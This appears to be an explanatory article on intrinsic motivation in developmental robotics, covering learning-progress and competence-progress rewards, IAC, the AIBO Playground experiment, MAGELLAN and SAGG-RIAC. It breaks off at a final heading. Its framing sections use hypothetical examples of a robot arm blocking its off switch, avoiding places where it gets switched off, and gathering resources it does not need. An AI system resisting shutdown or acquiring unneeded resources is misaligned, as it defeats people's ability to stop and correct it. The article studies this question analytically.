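# Learning progress and competence as motives in developmental robotics, and whether they lead to control-seeking

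## Robots that are rewarded for getting better

Developmental robotics, a branch of robotics and AI, studies how a machine could keep learning new skills throughout its life, roughly as a child does, without an engineer specifying each one in advance. Researchers turn theories from psychology and neuroscience into programs and run them on physical or simulated robots. Some of these theories concern motivation. Infants grasp, throw and bite things without being asked, and they get better at it. To do the same, a robot would need some signal in place of whatever motivates the infant.

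Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed many reward signals that an agent computes from its own learning or experience, with no outside task. These signals are called intrinsic motivation. Some of them reward improvement, so the robot gets a high reward when its predictions are becoming more accurate, or when it succeeds more often than before at goals it has set itself. Such a robot chooses what to practise, which raises the safety question of whether it would also come to resist being switched off or gather resources it doesn't currently need.

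### An arm, a ball and a reward

A robot arm on a table, with a camera above it and a ball within reach, can serve as an example. Most of the vocabulary for describing how it learns comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with trial and error. The arm and its control program are the agent. The state describes the situation at one moment, here the joint angles and the ball's position. An action is a command to the motors. Each action leads to a new state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the step, where s is the state before the action, a is the action and s′ is the state after it. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

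Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps further off has about a third of the weight. Because later rewards still count, an action that earns nothing now can be the best one available if it leads to states where the agent can earn more. Much of the later argument about control depends on this.

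Usually an engineer writes the reward function, for example 1 if the ball lands in the cup on the left and 0 otherwise. A robot arm trained on this reward learns only that task, and has to learn again if the cup moves. A goal-conditioned policy is more flexible because it takes both the current state and a goal as inputs and returns the next action. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards it. For the ball, the description could be two coordinates on the table, and the function would measure how close the ball is to them. The description can also be much looser, such as an instruction in words to find a red object. The paper defines a skill as a goal together with a policy for reaching it.

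In most work on agents with many goals, the engineer supplies the goals. An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", generates, selects and pursues its own. Its competence at a goal is how reliably it achieves that goal. For example, a robot arm that gets a ball to the far corner in three tries out of ten has a competence of 0.3 at that goal.

### What robotics took from psychology

Clark Hull's theory of motivation, dominant in the 1940s, held that animals act to reduce bodily deficits such as hunger or pain. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) recounts the main cases of animal behaviour that fitted this theory badly. Rhesus monkeys in Harry Harlow's laboratory worked at mechanical puzzles for long periods without food or any other reward, and Harlow's group introduced the term "intrinsic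 motivation" for this. Other monkeys learned actions that let them watch fellow monkeys through a window. Mice learned actions that produced only a click or a movement of the cage platform.

The click may attract the mouse because it is a new sound, or because the mouse made it happen. Roboticists drew on both explanations, the first mainly through Daniel Berlyne and the second through Robert White.

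Berlyne tied exploration to the novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity of what an animal perceives. He called these properties "collative" because each depends on a comparison. For example, whether a sound is novel or surprising depends on what the animal remembers and expects. He also observed that the most rewarding situations had an intermediate level of novelty.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, built on Berlyne's idea to define intrinsic motivation for robots. They proposed that a motive is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information regardless of what the information means. An intrinsic reward may therefore use the fact that the robot predicted sensor 7 badly, but not the fact that sensor 7 is the battery gauge. Under this definition, a motive can be extrinsic even if it comes from within. Their example is a child who does homework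 because he believes it will lead to his dream job, which is a separate outcome. Similarly, a reward for a full battery is extrinsic even though the robot computes it internally. It follows, though Oudeyer and Kaplan do not say so, that no intrinsic reward in their sense directly rewards a robot for guarding its charger. If a robot with such a reward does guard the charger, it does so because the charger helps it get some other reward.

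In *Motivation reconsidered*, the Harvard psychologist White (1959) argued against explaining play and exploration as drives like hunger. Hunger is a response to a disturbance in the body and subsides when the animal eats. Exploration, as Oudeyer and Kaplan summarise his objection, has different dynamics and restores no such balance. White proposed instead a motive to have effects on one's surroundings, which he called effectance and which had a satisfaction of its own. In a later monograph, quoted in *Mastering uncertainty*, a paper on the enjoyment of video games, he called this satisfaction a "feeling of efficacy" and said it included a sense of "having an influence on something". Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019), writing on the history of theories of motivation, say that Robert Woodworth anticipated White by stressing behaviour connected simply with the "pleasure of being a cause".

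People who cite White do not always distinguish having an effect from improving. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) does distinguish them. It takes effectance to mean observing that one's action has consequences, even unintended ones, and treats growth in one's skills separately. A robot arm that accidentally knocks a ball off a table has had an effect but may not have learned anything.

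Lintunen and colleagues use Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration (RIDE), published by Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel in 2020, as a formula that fits effectance. RIDE measures how much the agent's situation changed between consecutive observations, using a learned description that leaves out features the agent cannot affect. It then divides this change by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the resulting state. If the arm keeps knocking the ball to the same spot, the fourth knock earns half as much as the first and the hundredth earns a tenth, although the effect is the same each time. Lintunen and colleagues point out that this decline agrees with White's original usage, which required the effect to be novel. Recent texts on self-determination theory, the school of psychology that inherited the idea, drop that condition. Without it, the arm could collect the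 same reward indefinitely by repeating a single knock.

### Prediction and achievement

By the mid-2000s, roboticists had devised many rewards for curiosity but had no common way to describe them. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) reviewed the psychological theories, judged them too imprecise to program and sometimes inconsistent, and proposed a typology of rewards that a robot could compute. Its main division, between knowledge-based and competence-based motivations, is still the usual one.

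Knowledge-based motivations reward a robot based on how its predictions compare with what happens. Suppose a robot arm pushes a ball, predicts where it will stop, and receives a reward that grows with the error. The robot will repeat the pushes whose outcomes it predicts worst.

Competence-based motivations are about achieving goals. A robot arm might pick a spot on a table, try to move a ball there until it succeeds or time runs out, and then measure how far the ball is from the spot. The reward is based on that distance, for instance on how much closer the ball came than on earlier attempts at the same spot. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's scheme, the reward arrives only when the attempt is over and depends on how the attempt went, whatever the goal was.

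These two sorts of reward can lead to quite different behaviour, because predicting a thing and being able to change it are only loosely connected. The arm may predict perfectly that a ball rolling off the table will end up on the floor, yet have no means of getting it back. It can also learn to reach goals by trial and error without ever making an explicit prediction. Some experimental evidence suggests that the difference matters for learning. Baldassarre and colleagues report a comparison by Santucci's group, in which simulated learners used different intrinsic signals to decide which of a set of tasks to practise. Signals that measured improvement in the skill itself worked better than those based on prediction errors or on the reduction of those errors. Because the comparison measured efficient practice on tasks the experimenters had provided, it gives little evidence about what else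 a robot might do to keep the practice going.

A reward for improvement depends on how performance changes over time, not on its level. Such rewards can be competence-based or knowledge-based, but neither kind always rewards improvement. Oudeyer and Kaplan list a competence-based reward that is highest for the goals at which the robot performs worst, so an arm with that reward could keep trying shots it will never make. Among the knowledge-based rewards, one is for large prediction errors and another is for errors that are shrinking.

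The division between knowledge-based and competence-based rewards also doesn't show which rewards lead a robot to seek control. Colas and colleagues write that competence-based motivations "are about control", but Oudeyer and Kaplan class empowerment as knowledge-based. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what it later senses, and they class it this way because a robot computes it from the probabilities of observations. Lintunen and colleagues, however, use a reward derived from empowerment to model the use of skills. The classification of RIDE varies too, since Colas and colleagues count it as knowledge-based, under novelty, while Lintunen and colleagues match it to a facet of competence. Because the categories are so unsettled, it is safer to consider what an agent would have to do to get more of each particular reward.

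Three kinds of reward can be compared using a robot arm that moves a ball around a table. State coverage rewards an agent for visiting many different states, or for visiting them evenly, so the arm earns it by getting the ball to every part of the table and itself into every posture. Empowerment rewards an agent for being in states where its actions could greatly affect what happens next, so the arm earns it by keeping its hand beside the ball, whether or not it then moves the ball. Learning progress rewards an agent for how fast its predictions or competence have recently improved with practice, so the arm earns it while its success rate at getting the ball to the far corner is rising from two tries in ten to six. Learning progress measured by success at goals is called competence progress.

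### What counts as seeking control

"Control" is an awkward word in this literature because it covers ordinary skills. Oudeyer and Kaplan summarize the tradition of White and his successors as holding that people are motivated by the degree of control they can have over other people, external objects and themselves. Learning to put a ball where one wants it is learning to control an external object, and every skill involves control of that kind. If this counted as seeking control in the worrying sense, any robot that learned anything would be doing it, and the question of whether these motives lead to control-seeking would be trivial.

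Control-seeking here has the narrower meaning of preferring actions that preserve or widen what the agent can bring about, beyond what its present goal requires. Observers can identify it from behaviour without deciding whether the robot "wants" anything. The clearest sign is avoiding shutdown. The arm might block a person's hand reaching for the off switch, or learn to stay away from the part of the table where people tend to switch it off. Another sign is a preference for states with more options when the goal doesn't require them. The arm might also gather resources it doesn't need for the goal, such as pulling a second and a third ball within reach when its goal concerns only one.

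The qualification about the present goal is important because it excludes behaviour that the task requires, such as an arm fetching three balls in order to stack them. To test for more than this, an experimenter could offer the arm two equally quick ways of bringing a ball to its target, one that leaves the arm wedged against a wall and one that leaves it free to move. Both serve the present goal equally well, so a steady preference for staying free would have to come from something else, perhaps the value of being ready for the next goal. That preference would count as mild control-seeking.

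Shutdown needs a stricter rule. Interfering with an off switch counts as control-seeking even in the middle of a goal, because the switch exists so that people can stop the robot whatever it is doing. Almost any unfinished goal requires the robot to keep running, so without this rule, an arm that disabled its off switch to complete a push could be excused as having done only what the push required. An arm that keeps pushing until the power goes off has not interfered with the switch.

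Oudeyer and Kaplan said that their list of rewards was meant to show the variety of possible mechanisms, and that they would not comment on the behaviour each might produce. It is far from obvious whether rewarding learning progress or competence progress avoids the control-seeking that other intrinsic rewards can produce. An agent rewarded for improvement has to keep practising to keep getting rewards, which seems to give it a reason to stay switched on and keep its materials close by. But it gets no reward for holding influence that it learns nothing from.

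## How improvement is measured and turned into a reward

To reward a robot arm for improving, a program has to measure the improvement using only the arm's own record of predictions and attempts. Nearly every method defines learning progress as the difference between recent performance and earlier performance on the same measure. Since 1991, researchers have disagreed mostly about what to measure and which past attempts to use for comparison.

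### Why prediction error is a poor reward

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber began with a simpler reward. His 1990 system had a world model, which predicted what the agent would sense next, and a controller, which chose the actions. According to his later summary (Schmidhuber, 2010), the controller's reward was proportional to the model's prediction errors. He expected the reward for a situation to shrink as the model learned to predict it, so that the controller would move on to situations the model could not yet predict.

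Rewarding surprise works if the model can learn to predict everything the arm encounters. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that it fails when part of the world is random, because the prediction errors there never shrink. Suppose the arm's camera can turn towards a television that shows one of 1,024 pictures at random each second. Even a perfect model can only give each picture a probability of 1/1,024. If surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, the television produces 10 bits of surprise every second, however long the arm watches. If the model initially gives equal probability to eight places where a push could send the ball, the first push produces only 3 bits, and the figure falls towards zero as the model learns where pushes send the ball. An arm rewarded for surprise would therefore keep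 watching the television, which researchers call the noisy-television problem.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, derived the general form. For an ideal predictor,

expected surprise = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

where s is the new observation, h is the agent's history so far and θ stands for the rules of the environment. I is the information that the observation carries about those rules, and it shrinks as the agent learns them. H is the randomness that would remain even for someone who knew the rules completely, and it doesn't shrink. At the television, I is zero and H is 10 bits.

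Events that aren't random can also cause the trap. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but the robot would need to know every physical property of its body and the wall to predict it. A robot that seeks prediction errors could therefore keep ramming the wall, learning nothing and possibly damaging itself.

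Schmidhuber's remedy in 1991 was to reward the change in error. He added a confidence module, which learns how large the world model's error is likely to be in each situation. After each observation the program adjusts this module and compares its estimates:

reward = expected error before the adjustment − expected error after it

The reward is positive when predictions have become more reliable and negative when they have become less reliable. In front of the television, the estimated reliability fluctuates around a constant value, so the positive and negative rewards cancel out. Schmidhuber used a standard reinforcement-learning method to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards, so his controller could in principle take several unrewarded steps to reach a place where it could learn.

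Schmidhuber tested the system in a simulated two-dimensional world with 100 states, some of which responded predictably to the agent and some at random. He measured success by the model's error on the predictable responses. This error fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. Since he compared the system only with random search, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from rewarding the change in error rather than the error itself.

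### Comparing like with like

Progress is harder to measure in a robot that can do several different things. Suppose the arm has been pushing the ball, with an average prediction error of 0.6, and then turns its camera to a lamp that never changes, where its error is 0.1. Its error has dropped by 0.5 although it has learned nothing. According to Oudeyer and colleagues, a robot that compares its present error with its error a moment ago can get more reward from such switches than from getting better at one activity, so it ends up switching repeatedly.

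Schmidhuber's measure avoids this by comparing errors in exactly the same situation before and after one experience. That suits a grid of 100 states, but a physical robot almost never meets the same situation twice. One experience is also a small sample, so chance affects the result. The method also needs a model that learns slowly, since a model that memorises each example would show a large improvement after every one.

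Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), Oudeyer and colleagues' algorithm, compares errors within groups of similar situations that the robot forms for itself. The robot's sensorimotor space, which contains every combination of sensor readings and motor commands, starts as one region. The robot stores each experience, and when a region holds more than a set number of them, IAC splits it in two along one dimension, for instance at a certain motor speed. It chooses the dimension and splitting point that make the experiences on each side as alike as possible, and later splits the new regions in the same way.

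Each region has its own predictor, trained only on the experiences that fall inside it, and its own list of squared prediction errors. From that list the program computes

LP = ē(earlier) − ē(now)

where ē(now) is the average of roughly the last 25 errors in the region and ē(earlier) is the same average as it stood 15 experiences before. These are the typical settings that Oudeyer and colleagues give. If the average error in a region has fallen from 0.40 to 0.25, its learning progress is 0.15. A region of pure noise might stay at 0.50 and a mastered one at 0.02, and both then have a progress of zero.

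To choose an action, the robot lists candidates, finds the region each one would fall in, and takes the candidate whose region has the highest recent progress. Typically 35% of the time, it acts at random instead. Without these random actions, a region that the robot had left would keep its old score indefinitely, because the program updates a region's score only when the robot has new experiences there.

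In IAC, the reward at each step is the learning progress, and the robot's objective is to maximise the discounted sum of future rewards. In their experiments, however, Oudeyer and colleagues had the robot maximise only the next reward, to make the effects of the progress measure easier to see. The robot therefore never planned how to secure later learning opportunities, which limits what we can learn about control-seeking from its behaviour. A designer who also wants the robot to do a job can add a task reward. The main way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum, according to *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023).

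A first test used a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds, in a room with a toy. Sounds in one range of frequencies made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second range made it jump to the robot, so the distance between them was always about zero. Sounds in a third range made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on the wheel speeds in a way that was more complicated but could be learned. The robot had to predict the distance and was given no information about the three ranges. For about 250 steps it tried everything equally. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump and, once it could predict their effect, on the sounds that made the toy stand still. By then it spent 85% of its time on the latter and nearly all the rest on random actions. It largely ignored the range in which the toy moved at random.

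Over 100 repetitions, IAC learned to predict the still toy about 2.6 times faster than random choice. Oudeyer and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical version that always chose the action with the largest expected error, and IAC learned faster than that version too. This comparison is more direct evidence against rewarding error than Schmidhuber's test, though the room contained one zone of pure noise where a learner that seeks error was bound to get stuck.

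### The Playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues then put a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. It controlled these movements by setting five numbers, such as the angle of a bash or the depth of a crouch. Three sensors each returned 1 or 0, depending on whether the robot saw an object, had something in its mouth, or faced something swinging. The program rewarded progress in predicting these three values, and it included nothing about biting or hitting the toys.

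Random movement achieves little on such a mat, because most bites and bashes miss. The robot also had to be looking at the toy to notice a successful bash. After each action it waited about a second for everything to come to rest, so that no action affected the starting point of the next. Even with this simplification, one experiment took most of a day.

In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, the robot first acted at random. It then went through a series of phases, in each of which one activity dominated:

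1. It moved its head around without biting or bashing.
2. It bit in all directions, regardless of where the toy was.
3. It bashed in all directions.
4. It looked back and forth around one of the toys.
5. It bit towards the biteable toy, and often succeeded.
6. It bashed towards the toy that it could hit, and often succeeded.

To find out how typical this was, they recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a simulator on the recordings and ran IAC in it 200 times. In every run the robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy, and in 78% it went through a period of repeatedly bashing the other one. The full progression appeared in 34% of runs, with a phase of looking first, and undirected attempts before directed ones for both biting and bashing. In a large majority of runs, the robot focused on biting before it focused on bashing. Some runs went quite differently,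 including one in which the robot began by bashing the right toy.

Oudeyer and colleagues link the usual order to the number of settings each movement involves, which is two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. So the order depends on the movements the designers supplied as well as on the reward. The experiment also had no error-seeking robot on the mat for comparison. It does show that a robot can learn useful skills, in a roughly sensible order, when its only reward is for improving its predictions.

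### Progress at goals

The AIBO got better at biting because biting was a good way to improve its predictions. It might equally have learned to predict that its bites would miss, and then stopped trying, so if a designer wants skills, it makes sense to measure them directly.

Let C_t(g) be an agent's competence at goal g at time t, its probability of success. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress on the goal as the improvement that k further episodes of practice would bring:

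LP(g) = C_{t+k}(g) − C_t(g)

An agent should ideally choose what to practise based on how much it will improve at each goal, but it can't measure future improvement. Most methods therefore use the gain in competence over the last k episodes, C_t(g) − C_{t−k}(g), and assume that recent improvement will continue. This assumption fails when progress on a goal has just ended or is about to begin. When the arm has just mastered a shot, its past gain on that shot is still large, but its future gain is zero. A goal that requires grasping may become easy soon after the arm learns to grasp, even though the past gain on that goal is zero.

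Many methods use absolute learning progress, |C_t(g) − C_{t−k}(g)|, which counts a loss of competence the same as an equal gain. They do this because a neural network can partly forget one goal while training on another, and a drop in success is a sign that the forgotten goal needs practice again.

Competence doesn't have to be a yes-or-no matter. Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011), in *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, describe a successor to IAC in which competence is a negative number that rises towards zero as the result of an attempt gets closer to the goal, and counts as zero within a set tolerance. The algorithm divides the space of goals into regions, as IAC divides sensorimotor space. For each region it takes the most recent ζ attempts, adds up the competences in the older half and in the newer half, and computes

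interest = |older sum − newer sum| / ζ

With ζ = 20, suppose the ten older attempts average −0.4 and the ten newer ones −0.1. The sums are −4 and −1, so the interest is 3/20, or 0.15. The algorithm then draws its next goal mostly from regions with high interest.

The main evidence that competence progress is a better signal than progress in prediction comes from *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?* (Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli, 2013). The paper compared how quickly different signals led an agent to acquire several skills, and competence progress did best. The agent was a single simulated robot arm with continuous positions and movements, and its hierarchical architecture let it store skills separately. A likely reason for the result is that a program that predicts the effects of actions can finish learning before the arm has mastered the skill,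 or keep improving at predictions that the skill doesn't need.

### An example with three goals

Suppose the robot arm can practise three goals. Goal A is to push the ball to the near edge of the table, which it already manages 95% of the time. Goal B is to get the ball to the far corner, where its success rate starts at 30% and rises by 10 percentage points with each practice session until it levels off at 90%. Goal C is to put the ball on a shelf that the arm can't reach. The program chooses the goal for each session at random 20% of the time, and otherwise with probability proportional to recent progress.

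| Goal | Success rate | Progress per session | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, near edge | stays at 0.95 | 0 | 6.7% |
| B, far corner | 0.30 rising to 0.90 | 0.10 | 86.7% |
| C, shelf | stays at 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

B gets all of the 80% allocated by progress, because it is the only goal with any progress, plus a third of the random 20%. It will therefore take about seven sessions to give B the six sessions of practice it needs. A reward for high success would have kept the arm on A, and a reward for attempting the goal it does worst would have kept it on C. Once B levels off, none of the goals shows measured progress, so the program chooses among them at random until that changes.

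### How the estimates fail

In practice the program has to estimate the true success rates from its successes and failures, so luck affects the estimates. Suppose it estimates progress on A by comparing two successive batches of ten tries. A's true success rate isn't changing, yet the two measured rates will differ by about 0.07 on average, nearly as much as B's real gain of 0.10. With batches of 100 tries, the average difference falls to about 0.02, but each batch takes ten times as long to collect.

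Taking absolute values makes this worse, because bad luck then counts as progress as well as good luck. The effect is largest for goals the arm achieves about half the time. Suppose a fourth goal is to guess the outcome of a fair coin toss. The arm can never improve at it, but the success rates of two batches of ten guesses differ by about 0.18 on average, so the program would measure more progress there than on B, indefinitely. This is a new form of the noisy-television problem, though none of these papers includes this calculation. With signed progress, these differences would average to zero.

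Longer windows reduce the noise but make the program slow to detect that learning has stopped. If the program compares B's success rate with the rate three sessions earlier, B still shows progress for three sessions after it has levelled off. B also keeps its full 87% share during those sessions, because shares depend on relative progress and A and C have none.

Rewarding absolute progress can lead the program to return to a skill it is forgetting. If practice on B lowers the success rate on A from 0.95 to 0.75, signed progress on A is −0.20, and the program would avoid A except when choosing at random. Absolute progress on A is 0.20, twice that of B, so A's share of sessions rises to 60%. However, the program can only discover the drop by trying A, and until then it tries A in one session out of fifteen.

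The size of the goal space is a more basic obstacle. If each side of the table is divided into ten, there are 100 places the ball could go, and trying for each one twenty times takes 2,000 attempts. If a goal instead specifies six quantities with ten values each, there are a million combinations, and the arm would need 20 million attempts. Nguyen and colleagues note that when most goals are out of reach, even finding the few that the robot can reach may take an enormous number of attempts, because progress can guide the search only after the robot has sampled enough to detect some. In an unbounded space, no measure of progress can solve this alone. To address the problem, they add demonstrations from a human teacher.

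Finally, practice on one goal often improves performance on others. An arm that learns to push the ball to the far corner gets better at pushing it anywhere nearby, but a program that updates a goal's score only when the arm practises that goal won't record that wider improvement. The program could stop regularly to test the arm on every goal, which is accurate but slow. Or an engineer could sort the goals into groups and have the program keep one score per group. Gaven and colleagues object that such groups hide differences between their members and ignore any transfer from one group to another. The problem is especially hard for goals in ordinary language, because there are a great many possible goals and their relationships depend on what the words mean.

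### A language model that estimates its own competence

Gaven and colleagues' method, MAGELLAN, uses a large language model, a neural network trained on text, to estimate an agent's competence. The agent is a language model that chooses actions in a world described in words. A second version of the same model, with its own trainable additions, receives the goal and the scene as text, and a small network converts that version's internal representation into a predicted probability of success.

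The program trains this estimator on the goals and outcomes of the agent's 5,000 most recent episodes, giving more weight to the latest. Because the estimator represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, a success at growing carrots can also raise its prediction for growing tomatoes, which the agent may never have tried. To estimate past competence, the program keeps 100 earlier versions of the estimator. It measures learning progress on a goal as the absolute difference between the newest and oldest versions' predictions for that goal.

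A bandit algorithm then selects goals in proportion to this figure, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20%. Progress has a narrower role here than in IAC because it only determines which goal the agent practises next. The agent's reward is 1 if it achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent isn't trained to act in ways that raise its own progress.

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with four other ways of estimating absolute progress. Eval-ALP stops training at intervals and tests the agent on every goal separately. EK-Eval-ALP (EK stands for expert knowledge) tests only a sample of goals from each group that experts have defined. Online-ALP compares the older and newer halves of the agent's record on each goal, without running tests. EK-Online-ALP does the same for each expert-defined group.

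The tests took place in Little-Zoo, a text world built for the purpose, which contains furniture, water, seeds and young animals. The agent can grasp an object in two actions, but growing a lion takes at least ten, because the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a young herbivore and then feed the grown herbivore to the lion cub. A goal combines an instruction with a particular set of objects, which gives almost 20 million goals, most of them impossible because a necessary object is missing. The experiments used samples in which 80% of goals were impossible, 16% involved grasping, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% growing carnivores. Once only 20% of goals are chosen at random, one episode in 5,000 is a random attempt to grow a carnivore, so an agent that had to discover each of these goals by chance would get very little practice.

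Testing takes many extra episodes. To obtain reference values, Gaven and colleagues ran EK-Eval-ALP with 2,048 test episodes for each of five groups after every 1,000 training episodes, or about ten test episodes per training episode. Testing 25,000 goals separately would have taken even more, so they didn't run Eval-ALP and assumed that its error was zero. MAGELLAN came close to the reference values without any test episodes and was about as accurate as the methods with expert groups.

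The main experiment used a small language model with 248 million parameters, trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals in each of eight runs with different random seeds. Among the methods without expert groups (MAGELLAN, Online-ALP and uniformly random choice), only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of possible goal. EK-Online-ALP learned faster than MAGELLAN, but it was helped greatly by the experts, who had put all the impossible goals into a group of their own. It chose randomly between groups, so few of its random choices fell on impossible goals, whereas most of MAGELLAN's did.

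Gaven and colleagues also checked the estimates on goals the agent had never practised. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual success rates over training.

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
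| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Online-ALP assigns a competence of zero to any goal it has no record of. It scored perfectly on carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow them, which made zero the correct estimate. MAGELLAN and EK-Online-ALP both overestimated how well the agent would do with unfamiliar carnivores. An overestimate distorts progress less than competence, because progress is the difference between the current estimate and an older one, and any error they share cancels out. But Gaven and colleagues report errors only for competence, so the accuracy of the progress estimates used to choose goals can be judged only indirectly, from how well the agents learned.

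In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. When the agent was in the middle of learning about carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as EK-Online-ALP. When the agent wasn't progressing on anything, MAGELLAN's estimates gave it no advantage, and EK-Online-ALP found new things to learn sooner. A measure of progress helps an agent continue with what it is learning, but the agent still relies on random attempts to find something new to learn. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled text world to open-ended learning in real settings.

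### Measuring progress without retraining

MAGELLAN has to keep training its estimator as the agent learns. Measuring progress in prediction similarly requires continued training, since the program must repeatedly update a world model to see whether each observation improved it. Once trained, modern sequence models can also learn in context, improving their predictions from examples in their input without changing their weights. Elmoznino and colleagues investigated whether in-context learning could provide a measure of progress that needs less computation.

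Schmidhuber's kind of measure mostly doesn't work for in-context learners. It requires the model to learn from an observation and then predict that same observation again, but an in-context learner takes in an observation only by having it in its input, so the answer is already there. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore propose measuring improvement on later observations instead. The model predicts these twice, once with the original observation in its input and once with it masked, and the reward is the total improvement from including it.

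This substitute is also biased. Knowing where the ball is now helps a model predict where it will be a moment later, even if the model has learned nothing new about how balls move. This improvement in prediction is still rewarded as progress. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any reward computed from a finite number of such predictions, there is some environment in which the average reward differs from the information the agent gained. The proof assumes an ideal in-context learner, so better training wouldn't remove the problem.

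They do find an exception when an action's result doesn't depend on the current state, as when choosing which of several independent experiments to run next. In such settings, the new reward approaches the true information gain as the sequence of observations gets longer, and they report that it trained agents to explore optimally in controlled experiments. The exception doesn't cover the robot arm, because where a push sends the ball depends on where the ball already is.

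## How a robot chooses and practises its own goals

A program can compute learning progress for motor commands or for goals. The AIBO on its play mat chose among commands, which was feasible because five numbers described every movement it could make. This approach fails when a robot has many joints. Developmental roboticists have had more success with robots that first choose a goal and then look for a movement that achieves it.

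### Why goals are easier to explore than commands

Suppose each movement of the robot arm depends on 32 numbers, each with ten possible values. There would be 10³² possible movements. Most would miss the ball, and many of the others would push it to the same place in slightly different ways. The ball's final position can be described with just two numbers, so with ten values for each there would be only 100 goals.

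In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2012) point out that a robot that explores by trying different commands may learn ten ways of pushing a ball forward when it could have learned to push it in ten directions. Rewarding progress in prediction doesn't prevent this, because each new variant of the push gives the robot something more to predict. The robot also has to sample each part of the command space before it can compare the parts, and Baranes and Oudeyer put the practical limit for such methods at nine or ten control dimensions.

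SAGG-RIAC (Self-Adaptive Goal Generation with Robust Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity) works on two time scales and selects goals on the longer one. It scores the interest of each region of the goal space by absolute competence progress, as does the algorithm that Nguyen and colleagues describe. It makes 70% of its choices by picking a region with a probability that grows with interest and drawing a random goal inside it. It draws another 20% from the whole goal space. For the last 10%, it picks a region by interest and sets a goal close to the one where the robot has done worst.

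On the shorter time scale, the robot tries to reach the goal, which in the main experiments was a position for the hand of a simulated arm. The program used stored experience to estimate which small joint movement would bring the hand closer, made that movement and checked the result. If the hand had not moved as predicted, the arm made a few small random movements from its current position to improve the estimate before continuing.

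A robot that hasn't yet learned how far it can reach will set itself many impossible goals, so every attempt has a limit. The arm had to stop once it had made 1.5 times the movement that the goal should have required. For very large goal spaces, Baranes and Oudeyer added a rule that ended the attempt when several rounds of random movements in a row had brought the hand no closer. They also let the program learn from failures. When the hand missed its goal, the program could record the place it had reached as a goal achieved with full competence, and so quickly learn which regions were within reach.

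Baranes and Oudeyer compared SAGG-RIAC with random goals, random commands, and commands chosen by progress in prediction. They ran each method 15 times on an arm with 15 joints and tested each run on 100 positions the hand could reach. When nearly the whole goal space was within reach, both ways of choosing goals beat both ways of choosing commands. SAGG-RIAC learned faster than random goals and ended up more accurate. Choosing commands by progress in prediction did worse than choosing them at random.

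The results changed with the size of the goal space. When it was 100 times as large as the area within reach, SAGG-RIAC was the only method that learned efficiently, because random goals were nearly always impossible. At 400 and 900 times, SAGG-RIAC did worse than random commands. Baranes and Oudeyer concluded that a person would still have to set at least rough limits on the goals. The results also depended on the number of joints. With seven joints and a goal space about nine times as large as the reachable area, random commands could beat random goals, although SAGG-RIAC did better than either.

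Early in one run, the arm spent a period attempting almost nothing but impossible goals, because the program used absolute progress and so counted a fall in competence as interest. The program's first regions were large, and some consisted mostly of unreachable positions with a small reachable area at the edge. Average competence in these regions started high, because the hand had already visited the reachable area, and then fell as attempts elsewhere in the region failed. The arm went back to reachable goals once the program had divided these regions more finely.

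Two other simulated robots gave similar results. A four-legged robot had to learn movements set by 24 numbers, and its goals specified its final position and the direction it should face. After 10,000 trials, it could travel nearly twice as far forwards and backwards with SAGG-RIAC as it could by exploring commands, and up to three times as far sideways. Another robot cast a fishing line with an arm set by four numbers, and its goals were places for the float to land. SAGG-RIAC was more accurate than random commands after 1,000 casts that reached the water. Its errors rose slightly after 6,000 such casts, when the robot discovered new movements for spots it had already mastered. The program's estimates blended neighbouring examples, so they temporarily got worse.

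### The goal exploration loop

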